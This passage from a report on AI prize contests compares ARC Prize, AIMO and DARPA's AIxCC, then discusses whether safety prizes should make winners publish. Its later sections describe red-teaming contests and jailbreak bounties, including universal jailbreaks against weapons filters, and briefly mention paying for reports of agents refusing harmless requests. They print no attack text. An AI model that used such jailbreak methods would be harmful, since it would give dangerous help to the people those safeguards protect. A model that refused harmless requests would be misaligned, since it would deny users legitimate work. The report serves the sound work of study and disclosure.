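This pattern might mean that few people have the skill to win, or that few can afford the training compute. A sponsor's credits would help only with the second problem. To tell the two explanations apart, organisers could ask every highly placed team how much compute it used for training and who paid for it. AIMO already requires winners to report how they trained their models, so the question wouldn't add much to their work.

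### Which grand prizes remain?

Chen won ARC Prize's grand prize for ARC-AGI-2, and the four teams that scored above 85% shared another $150,000. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

AIMO's reward for solving 47 of 50 problems also went unclaimed, by Nakago's account. The reward was exactly $1,589,248, and first place was worth about $270,000, according to a forum post from the contest's early weeks (Deleted User 968128, 2025, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*). NII says that AIMO "awarded over $2.5M in prizes" in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with an unclaimed reward of that size. By another count, the year's prize pool was about $2.2 million, which would leave only about $600,000 to pay out without the reward for 47. NII's figure probably includes prize money that nobody won.

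AIMO's $5 million grand prize also appears to be unclaimed, although an open system has now done roughly what the prize requires. NVIDIA entered a system built on its Nemotron models in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Olympiad's own graders marked its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports a score of 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal boundary given in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Google DeepMind's closed system had reached the gold standard a year earlier.

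Under the terms that XTX Markets published in 2024, a gold-level score wins the $5 million grand prize only in a competition that AIMO has approved. NVIDIA competed at the Olympiad itself, and there is no sign that AIMO has accepted this as a qualifying event or paid the prize. NII's total for the year, published around the time of the Olympiad, is only half the amount of the grand prize.

NVIDIA's system also used far more computing than an AIMO contest allows. The full run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 for each of the six problems. Entries in the third AIMO contest had a tenth of a GPU-hour per problem, 8,000 times less, and ran on H100s, which are older and slower than the GB200s NVIDIA used. NVIDIA's system didn't need the full run, since it had found all six of the proofs it submitted after 1,464 GPU-hours, but even that works out to 244 per problem, more than 2,000 times the contest's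 allowance.

Extra hardware hardly mattered in the AIMO and OpenAI experiment, but a compute cap may be a much tighter constraint when systems have to write proofs. In that experiment, a small model only had to produce a number, and running it on a larger machine couldn't give it abilities it lacked. NVIDIA's system had to write complete proofs, and it searched for them by generating about 700 million tokens and checking each candidate with a panel of verifiers.

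One other result suggests that open models can reach gold cheaply. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a company that makes coding software, gave the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash 30 points on the same problems by keeping its best score on each problem across several attempts. The prices Cline reports cover only the single best run. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three, so this method can raise a mediocre score to medal level. An official entrant has to choose which proof to submit without knowing how the graders will mark it.

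Even a model with a well-founded claim to a gold medal might not do as well in a contest that caps computing. Nitarach cites tests by AIMO's hosts in which another open Nemotron model, whose makers claimed gold-level performance on the 2025 Olympiad, did worse than gpt-oss-120b on the third contest's problems, however many attempts each model had. Neither Nemotron nor DeepSeek would be eligible for AIMO's proof-writing contest of June 2026, which admits only three model families. The chance of winning the $5 million now depends largely on which competitions AIMO approves and how much computing they allow.

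## What did credits and fixed budgets do in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge?

Unlike ARC Prize and AIMO, AIxCC let entrants use closed models. DARPA recruited companies that sell these models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to act as suppliers. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) barred them from competing because they were "collaborators", meaning organisations that had signed a research agreement with DARPA to support or advise the contest. Almost anyone else outside government could enter, provided the team included a US citizen or permanent resident.

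DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, before large language models existed. Its entrants built systems that attacked and defended small programs written for a simplified operating system. These systems relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. AIxCC moved to real software and added language models, which entrants had to buy from a few companies.

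### Paying teams before the final

DARPA planned to award $29.5 million in three stages. Up to seven small businesses would receive $1 million each for a written proposal, the top seven teams in the 2024 semifinal would receive $2 million each, and the top three finalists would share $8.5 million. If DARPA made every award, it would pay out $21 million, or 71% of the total, before the final.

The small-business proposal consisted of a one-page abstract and up to 20 pages on how the company would build its system and why the plan was feasible. DARPA paid the winners in March 2024, five months before the semifinal, and didn't require them to publish anything in return. One winner, the New York security company Trail of Bits, later came second in the final.

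The small-business award also split Team Atlanta. Georgia Tech and Samsung weren't eligible for the money, so their partner Zellic left to apply for it, according to Team Atlanta.

DARPA originally planned to pay five semifinalists but raised the number to seven (DARPA, 2023). Nearly 40 of the 42 teams that entered submitted a system. The semifinal had a compute cap much like Kaggle's. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), each system ran on three servers of the same specification, without internet access. It could call commercial models only through the organisers' server, and entrants couldn't use models they had trained themselves.

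For each challenge, a system had four hours and could spend up to $100 on model calls. Trail of Bits (2024) said these limits made it ration model calls and pursue the most promising leads first. This approach may help explain why its system was still cheap to run a year later, when the budget was much larger.

In the semifinal, the teams' systems together found 22 planted flaws in five projects, including the Linux kernel, and patched 15. To reach the final, a team had to find flaws in more than one category (DARPA). A team could therefore qualify for $2 million without using much computing in the semifinal. It still needed skilled staff, and most teams had to pay them without knowing whether they would win anything.

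### Credits for development and budgets for the contest

The labs' credits for the final were for building the systems. Each of the three labs donated $350,000 in total, and every team had $150,000 to spend on model calls. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each team also received $100,000 for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For the semifinal, the labs had given each team only $5,000 in model credits, and Microsoft had provided Azure credits.

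These sums didn't limit what a team could spend on development. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS*, their report on Team Atlanta's system, that teams could exceed the model credits if they paid the difference. So a rich entrant could still gain an advantage before the contest, as in ARC Prize and AIMO.

Once a round began, each team had a fixed budget. The final stage had four rounds, and only the last counted towards the prizes.

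| Round in 2025 | Scored | Model calls per team | Cloud computing per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1, April | No | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Exhibition 2, May | No | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Exhibition 3, June | No | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Final, late June | Yes | $50,000 | $85,000 |

Each finalist could use $275,000 of computing across the four rounds. Development support raised that to $525,000, equal to about a quarter of its $2 million semifinal award.

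DARPA gave teams accounts rather than cash, so they couldn't keep what they didn't spend. Each team had separate budgets for models and cloud computing, and if it exceeded either one, DARPA ignored everything it submitted afterward. Within these budgets, a team could make many cheap model calls or a few expensive ones, and rent GPUs or ordinary processors. A fixed machine, like those in the Kaggle contests, doesn't allow these choices.

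Money alone didn't guarantee enough access to the models. Labs limit how much text a customer can send per minute, and Anthropic's usual limit was too low for a system working on several software projects at once. The organisers negotiated limits more than four times as high for the final. A small team buying its own access might have been unable to spend its money fast enough.

### Outside servers, misuse and custom models

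During a round, a system could contact only the competition's server, the approved commercial models and whatever sites it needed to build the software it was testing. It couldn't use other companies' computers or private services without approval. Without these restrictions, a team with its own data centre could have avoided the budget limit by doing most of the work there.

DARPA also prohibited teams from spending credits on unrelated work or using another team's resources. Either could lead to disqualification.

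For the final, DARPA lifted its ban on custom models. Teams could train a model elsewhere, but had to run it on Azure within the round's budget and get approval at least seven days before the round. They also had to publish the model's weights and architecture and give the organisers everything needed to reproduce it. The training data could stay private as long as the organisers had access. The rules banned models that merely memorised which projects had which flaws.

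Few teams used this freedom. *SoK*, a detailed review of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that two teams trained open-weight models further, but only one, Team Atlanta, used its model in the final. The model helped find the code relevant to a patch. Training was expensive and its results uncertain, whereas a team could quickly get good results by writing better prompts for a commercial model. The labs' credits also made commercial models cheaper to use.

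Members of three competing teams and of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, helped write the review. They had unusually good access to logs and code, but they weren't independent.

### The results, and why the counts differ

The final lasted about 143 hours. A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for patching it, and it could earn more by linking the two correctly. Points for proofs and patches fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. DARPA also reduced a team's score on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong.

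This penalty decided second place. Without it, Theori, a security company, would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220. Only about a third of Theori's patches counted as correct, so it lost 16 points and, in effect, $1.5 million in prize money.

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, not 63, so CyberScoop reported that the teams had found 77% and patched 61%. The correction raised these rates to 86% and 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, but it is the share of all planted flaws that they patched (43 of the 63). The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

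Sources also disagree on the number of flaws and challenges. DARPA counted 18 real flaws, 11 of them patched, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. The later figures may include flaws the organisers confirmed after DARPA's announcement. The review lists 48 scored challenges and 5 unscored ones, Kim and colleagues give a total of 55, and Fuzzing Brain, the team that came fourth, gives 60. None of them explains the difference.

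DARPA contrasted the 86% success rate in the final with 37% in the semifinal. Larger budgets may have helped, since each team had about $940 per challenge for model calls, up from $100. But the teams also had another year, newer models and three practice rounds, and the organisers used different software and changed the scoring. The comparison therefore can't show how much the extra money contributed.

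### Did spending more lead to a higher score?

No team used its full budget in the final. Together, the seven teams spent about $356,000 of the $945,000 available, and they used less than a quarter of the money set aside for models. The table combines spending and submission figures from the review.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Cloud spending | Model spending | Share of budget used |
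|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 77% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 29% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 24% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 56% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 43% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 | 6% |

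Teams that spent more on models placed higher, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which spent nearly the same amount, were out of order. Cloud spending matched the ranking much less closely. Trail of Bits came second with the second-smallest cloud bill, while Fuzzing Brain spent more than three times as much and came fourth. The rank correlation with the final score, where 1 means an identical order, is 0.96 for model spending and 0.43 for cloud spending.

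Language models may have been "money well-spent", as Trail of Bits (2025) put it, but the correlation between spending and score is weak evidence for this because success also caused spending. Systems made more model calls to patch the flaws they found, and made none once they had crashed. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory early in the contest, which explains both its low score and its low bill.

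The team 42-b3yond-6ug is the best counterexample to the link between model spending and rank. It relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models, but found 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta. It finished sixth largely because a software bug kept it from submitting most of its patches. Without that bug, the link would probably look weaker.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between scores to reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout the seven phases of the final, whereas Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth. One likely cause was Wireshark, a network traffic analyser that needed about a terabyte of disk space once a system had prepared it for testing. Some systems seem to have crashed when their disks filled up.

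The reviewers also tried simple tools on the 63 planted flaws. An ordinary fuzzer with no language model found 34. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given proof of each flaw, for a total of about $120 in model calls. The reviewers concluded that a team could have finished in the top three by applying such tools reliably.

These tests were easier than the contest because the fuzzer ran only on parts of the software known to contain flaws, and neither tool had to manage dozens of challenges at once. Models did help the finalists, six of whose systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often where an input had to follow a complicated format.

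DARPA could probably have offered smaller computing budgets without changing the winner. If it had halved both budgets, only Team Atlanta would have reached the limit on model spending, and only Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish would have reached the limit on cloud computing. Team Atlanta would have had to lose more than 44% of its score to fall behind Trail of Bits. The larger budgets let teams experiment without worrying much about cost, and the organisers kept any unspent money. But an overrun could still be disastrous, so some teams may have held back to stay safely within the limit.

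Practice rounds helped teams learn to control spending. Fuzzing Brain reports that it used up its OpenAI credits in one round because its system analysed code that no input could reach. It then added a step to identify reachable code first. That round was presumably a practice round, since the team spent only $3,100 on OpenAI models in the final.

### What the $152 figure measures

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines its figure of $152 per task as the cost of each success, not the cost of searching a software project. A success could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report or a bundle linking these together.

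DARPA says the teams spent $359,000, which would have paid for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. The review's figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA probably counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Without duplicates, the average cost of a success was about $830.

The closest equivalent to ARC's cost per task is each team's spending per software challenge, which averaged about $960 across the 53 challenges in the review. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per flaw it found, including the cost of its patches. That is within the range of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which DARPA says run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the contest figures leave out the cost of the staff who built the systems. Team Atlanta had about 30 people and Trail of Bits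 had 8 to 10, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

### What the teams released

To collect the $2 million semifinal prize and enter the final, a team had to agree to release its semifinal and final systems under a recognised open-source licence. The deadline was two weeks after the final, and if a team missed it, DARPA could publish the system itself.

This gave teams a much stronger reason to publish than ARC Prize could offer. MindsAI gave up a $25,000 prize when it kept its ARC system private in 2024. A team that refused DARPA's terms would have lost $2 million and any chance of winning another $4 million. Because teams had to publish whether or not they won, the public also got the four systems that won nothing in the final.

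The rule exempted commercial products, such as the labs' models, and anything a team had owned before the contest began in March 2024, so a security company could keep its older tools private. Four teams published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three published theirs later.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven systems more than six months later and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its system for the contest's Azure environment, which the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of cloud storage. The generous budget probably contributed to the problem, because a team with $85,000 of cloud computing has little reason to make its system run on one computer.

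That verdict may be too harsh on some teams. Chin and colleagues themselves report that three teams had released standalone versions since the contest and that a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Chin and colleagues also had an interest in the verdict, since they included leading members of Team Atlanta and were presenting their own software for running the contest systems.

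Their software runs on a local machine and sets a dollar limit on each system's model calls. They adapted Team Atlanta's system to it, tested eight open-source projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. The published code was therefore still valuable, but making it portable took people who knew the original system well. Virtualization Review reported that Samsung was already using Team Atlanta's system internally in September 2025, but Samsung had helped build it.

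DARPA and ARPA-H seem to have foreseen some of this difficulty, given the $1.4 million in integration prizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests also include a track with small budgets, so that some entrants design for volunteers and small companies from the start. They propose another track for open-weight models, which would let people run a winning system without paying a lab.

### Suppliers, then competitors

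It's hard to tell how much the credits helped outsiders. No lab was allowed to enter, so an outsider, or a team that included one, was almost certain to win. By the time the labs gave out their $50,000 credits, DARPA had already chosen the seven finalists and awarded each $2 million. That award was worth more than 13 times the labs' development credits, and teams could use it to pay staff. AIxCC is therefore better evidence for paying promising teams early than for giving them credits, although DARPA didn't test either policy separately.

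The credits gave small teams access to the same models as large ones. Trail of Bits came second with about a third as many people as Team Atlanta, and Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, came fourth. Each had $2 million, so they might have managed without donated credits, but they would have had less money for engineers.

The arrangement was cheap for the labs. Their donations for the final totalled $1.05 million at list prices, less than 4% of the contest's planned prize money, and supplying the service presumably cost them less than the list price. They also gained experienced users. About 69% of the teams' model spending in the final went to Anthropic and 25% to OpenAI. Request counts can be a misleading guide to spending. Team Atlanta made most of its requests to OpenAI's models but spent about two-thirds of its model money on Anthropic's.

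DARPA also wanted the final to benefit the labs. One of its stated aims was to encourage the adaptation of AI models to security work. It required teams to record their prompts and the models' responses, and planned to publish the contest data. The labs can study this material and the released systems, though there is no direct evidence that they have used either to improve their products.

By early 2026, at least two of the suppliers were themselves using AI to find software flaws. Zhang and colleagues point to the "striking performance" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in finding and repairing bugs. Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches. AIxCC's emphasis on patching addressed that complaint.

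Stronger models should also let entrants build simpler systems, as Zhang and colleagues expect. Much of the finalists' work went into making up for what 2025 models couldn't do reliably, so that work may lose value as models improve. If DARPA repeated the contest with the same ban on collaborators, it would exclude some of the companies best able to find flaws, and the winning score would be a poorer guide to what AI can do.

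## Should a safety prize require winners to publish?

ARC Prize and AIMO pay only winners who publish. Supporters of the same rule for a safety prize might argue that a safety method helps most when every AI developer can use it, that nobody should trust the method until others have checked it, and that prize money should pay for something that benefits the public.

That reasoning suits a prize for defences, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but it suits red-teaming less well. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a winning entry may be a working attack. Many look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

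### Testing the argument

Developers don't protect their models equally well. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the security research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) compared the safeguards on frontier models and found that some were about a hundred times stronger than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming contests, shows a smaller gap between two models it tested in November 2026. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the better methods were public, developers with weaker safeguards could copy them.

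But developers may also differ in which drawbacks they will accept. In early 2025, more than a year before FAR.AI measured the gap, Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so a company that knows how to build such a filter may still decide against it. Developers could also share a method among themselves without publishing it.

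Other people can check an unpublished result if the sponsor gives them access. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that, before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and three outside groups reviewed how it had done so. The evaluator METR (2025) reviewed this work and published its criticisms, including that OpenAI had no clear public criteria for classifying a model as highly capable. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to confidential drafts, but METR's conclusions stayed the same. A private check can therefore be serious, though readers have to trust the reviewer and can't repeat the work.

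Whether a prize should produce something public depends on who funds it. A lab that rewards attacks on its own product can reasonably keep the details private while it makes repairs, and its users benefit from the repairs without reading about the attack. A charity or government has less reason to fund findings that only one company will see, because the company could have paid for them itself. Even then, the public result could be a count of how many people attacked the model and how many succeeded, rather than the winning entry.

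### What publication can damage

Attackers can use a published collection of jailbreaks immediately. A developer can block known attacks on a closed model that runs on its own servers, but not on the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Weedon (2025) made the latter point about gpt-oss in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*.

Publishing attacks on open-weight models may be less dangerous than it seems, because anyone with the skill to retrain such a model can remove its refusals and then has no need for a jailbreak. The greater danger is that an attack found on an open model will also work on a closed one. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, reports that a team in OpenAI's public red-teaming contest for gpt-oss showed that its finding also applied to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

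Contest scoring can make a published attack more useful to attackers. OpenAI's judges gave up to ten points for reproducibility, and awarded all ten only for a program that automatically demonstrated the problem across variations. Judges can easily check such a program, but attackers can also easily misuse it once it is published.

A safety test can lose its value when someone publishes it. Suppose a model fails 9% of a set of 200 attacks, and its developer trains it on those attacks until it fails only 2%. It might still fail 9% of new ones. ARC Prize hides its puzzles for the same reason, but a misleading safety score can do far more harm than a misleading puzzle score because it might persuade a company to release a dangerous model. Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed public tests give a false sense of security. A sponsor can detect the problem by publishing half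 the attacks and keeping the rest secret. If a model fails 2% of the public half and 9% of the hidden half, with 200 attacks in each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A researcher who proves that a frontier model has a flaw may reveal something its owner keeps secret, such as the model's private instructions or an unreleased safeguard. An open-release rule keeps labs from entering ARC Prize, but the contest can go on without them. In a safety prize, the lab usually supplies the model that entrants test, so if the rule drives the lab away, they may have nothing important to test.

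### How organisers have handled disclosure

Organisers of red-teaming contests have chosen very different terms.

| Contest | Prize money | Participants | What they may disclose | Announced outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Kaggle, August 2025 | $500,000 | Over 5,900 people; over 600 submissions | Everything, after the deadline | Ten winners, $50,000 each |
| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025–26 | $25,000 for the main reward; $50,000 since July 2026 | Not announced | Nothing | Not announced |
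| Anthropic invitation bounty, from August 2024 | Up to $15,000 for a jailbreak | 183 | Not stated in its announcement | Nobody won the main reward |
| Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Thousands | Their attacks, from 30 days after the end | About 62,000 successful attacks; 161 people paid |

OpenAI's Kaggle contest came closest to ARC Prize's rule. Entrants could submit up to five new problems with gpt-oss-20b and had to write up how they had found them (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*). They kept each finding in a private dataset until the deadline, which stopped rivals from copying it. All the findings then became public, whether or not they had won. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

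A copy of the contest page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a German research centre with a team in the contest, gives over 5,900 participants. The first count is probably lower because someone copied the page before the deadline. Most entrants evidently submitted nothing. One of the ten winning teams came from Holistic AI, a small company that worked with University College London.

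OpenAI also promised to publish a report and an open dataset of the findings it had validated. More than a year later, neither seems to have appeared, and no 2026 edition seems to have followed. Researchers can still read the entrants' accounts because the contest rules made them public. This is a good reason to require entrants to publish rather than rely on a sponsor's promise to do so later. But without the validated dataset, readers can't tell which of several hundred reported problems OpenAI accepted as real.

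OpenAI's biology bounties require confidentiality rather than publication. They reward universal jailbreaks, where one method gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list. In the first, in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 for a set of prompts that together worked on all ten. Applicants needed an invitation or approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

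OpenAI (2025) kept those terms for a GPT-5 round that September. The April 2026 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, had five questions instead of ten. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000, still under an NDA. OpenAI didn't say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. It may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find or because too few skilled people were applying, but outsiders can't tell which.

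Anthropic also chose its participants but published more about what they found. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited people to attack a safeguard before its launch. Anthropic later reported that 183 active participants had spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a newer version in May 2025 and moved participants to a bounty for Claude Opus 4 later that month. Neither bounty announcement gives confidentiality terms.

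Between those bounties, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for about a week in February 2025. HackerOne, which ran the event, reported in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that there were 339 participants and that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One of those teams used a universal jailbreak. The demonstration version differed from the earlier prototype, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a sponsor shouldn't be very reassured when a small invited group fails to break a system.

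Gray Swan's contest with the UK AI Security Institute allowed publication but didn't require it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the contest. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants attacked AI agents without knowing which company had made each one, and anyone who tried to find out risked disqualification. AI judges gave instant verdicts, which participants could appeal to experts from the British and American governments. The organisers paid for many small successes as well as the highest totals, and set aside $10,000 for reports of agents refusing harmless requests.

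Gray Swan counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the results into a benchmark in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. According to NIST, the US standards agency, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts in a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models and $40,000 in prizes, and they beat every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Gray Swan then opened a challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. Its announcement in *Latest News* gave no disclosure terms.

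### What secrecy costs

One objection to keeping findings secret is that people can't defend against a weakness they don't know about. Anthropic faced this objection in Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large organisations access to its Mythos model. Anthropic initially required these partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Some partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement in May 2026, after critics argued that it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

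An NDA on jailbreaks creates a similar problem. If an attack on one company's model also works on a rival's, the person who found it can't warn the rival, and the first company may have little reason to warn it.

Secrecy also protects users less when attackers are likely to find the same flaw themselves. Anthropic says this is now happening with software, as different AI models find the same bugs. The same may be true of jailbreaks. The 62,000 successes in the 2025 Gray Swan contest average about 2,800 per model, and many must have exploited the same weaknesses.

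A sponsor that controls the findings can also hide the ones that embarrass it. Weedon asked whether OpenAI's contest would lead to real changes or only to documentation. Under a full NDA, outsiders can't find out, nor can they check whether a repair worked. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a researcher's claim that a jailbreak still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it as resolved. The claim is one person's account, reported second-hand, but a researcher bound by an NDA couldn't have made it publicly.

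Labs sometimes disclose bad results, as Anthropic did with its public challenge, but a contest with 339 participants would have been hard to keep quiet. The results of a private bounty are much easier to hide.

Secrecy may also make a contest less attractive. If about 600 submissions had equal chances in OpenAI's Kaggle contest, each was worth about $830 in expected prize money, which is little for up to three weeks' work. Many entrants probably also wanted publicity. Holistic AI, for example, announced its win. A sponsor who forbids publication should therefore expect to pay more or offer another reward. Gray Swan offered its ten highest scorers fast-tracked job interviews, which rewarded them without revealing their attacks.

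OpenAI could pay more for jailbreaks. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised its top reward for an exceptional critical flaw in its software to nearly $172,000. That is more than three times the biology reward.

### Choosing how much to release, and when

A sponsor doesn't have to apply one disclosure rule to every entry. The right rule depends mostly on what the winner has produced.

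| Winning work | Suitable rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defence | Publish it in full | Anthropic's description of Constitutional Classifiers |
| A flaw its developer can repair | Delay publication | Anthropic's deadlines for software flaws |
| A weakness in several developers' models | Tell those developers first, then publish | The gpt-oss finding that also applied to o4-mini |
| A safety test | Publish the method and results, but not the questions | Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker |
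| A jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon | Judge it in a secure environment and publish only totals | OpenAI's biology bounty, if OpenAI also released totals |

Full publication is the best default for defences. Attackers can study a published defence, but a defence that works only while its design is secret will fail as soon as somebody leaks the design or works it out. Tools that search for flaws, such as the systems that AIxCC teams released, need more care because attackers could run them too.

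Delayed release gives a developer time to repair a flaw without letting the developer keep it secret forever. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws that Anthropic reports to other organisations and 45 days for the rest. A developer that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a repair is available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the repair.

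Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline for serious bugs from 90 days to 30 because the old policy was based on the assumption that "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely" (quoted in Zorz, 2026: *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). If attackers have an even chance of finding a flaw within 60 days, and that risk stays constant, they have about a 29% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 65% chance within 90, so a long delay provides much less protection than it appears to.

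But a short deadline helps only if it makes developers fix flaws faster. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of repairs for only 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, but publishing the unrepaired flaws on schedule could expose many users. According to Quartz, Anthropic has said that Mythos can write a working attack for a flaw on its first try in more than 83% of cases. Attackers with a similar model would therefore need little time after publication.

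Sponsors also find it hard to keep to their own deadlines. Zorz reports that Anthropic was still holding back serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. A safety prize should set the publication date before the contest starts and say who may extend it. Gray Swan's wait ends on a fixed date, 30 days after the contest closes, whether or not the labs have repaired anything.

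**Telling affected developers first** works best when the sponsor can find all of them. Before awarding a prize for a jailbreak, a sponsor could test it on other companies' models and warn the developers of any that were vulnerable. No developer should be able to veto publication. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers software flaws it finds in other people's products, allows the company to disclose a flaw publicly if the other party fails to act. Anthropic plans to call in an outside coordinator when a maintainer hasn't answered for 15 days, and a government institute could fill that role for a safety prize. These steps don't work well for open-weight models, because nobody knows everyone who runs a copy.

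**Publishing the method but not the data** suits tests, because researchers can judge how the organiser built a test without seeing its questions. Gray Swan does this for its 17 benchmarks, keeping the questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. This works poorly for most jailbreaks, because others can often rebuild the attack from an explanation of how it works, even if the exact wording is withheld.

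**Secure judging** is the safest choice when even a small leak could do great harm. Entrants attack the model on the organiser's platform, and judges examine the results there without releasing them. To keep the sponsor from hiding failures, the rules should require it to announce how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded, whatever the result. Anthropic published roughly these figures for its 2024 bounty without disclosing any attack. At least some of the judges should work for someone other than the lab, as they did in Gray Swan's contest, because outsiders won't be able to check their decisions.

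## Should a safety prize limit computing or supply it?

The ARC and AIMO contests cap evaluation compute partly so that outsiders can compete with companies. A cap suits a sponsor that wants to know which program does best on a given machine. Many safety prizes instead pay for findings about AI models, such as situations in which they ignore instructions. If a cap leads entrants to study small models, their findings may not hold for the large models that people use.

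### What small models can miss

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, is the best test of this problem so far. Its organisers, from New York University, FAR.AI and elsewhere, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Models usually improve as developers make them bigger and train them for longer, so an exception might reveal a flaw in the training. In the launch post, *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, the organisers also asked how big a model had to be before such problems appeared. If models with under a billion parameters were big enough, academic researchers would find the problems easier to study.

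The Inverse Scaling Prize had no compute cap, but a cap could have hidden some of its results. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the problem wasn't specific to GPT-3. Training compute across all the models ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

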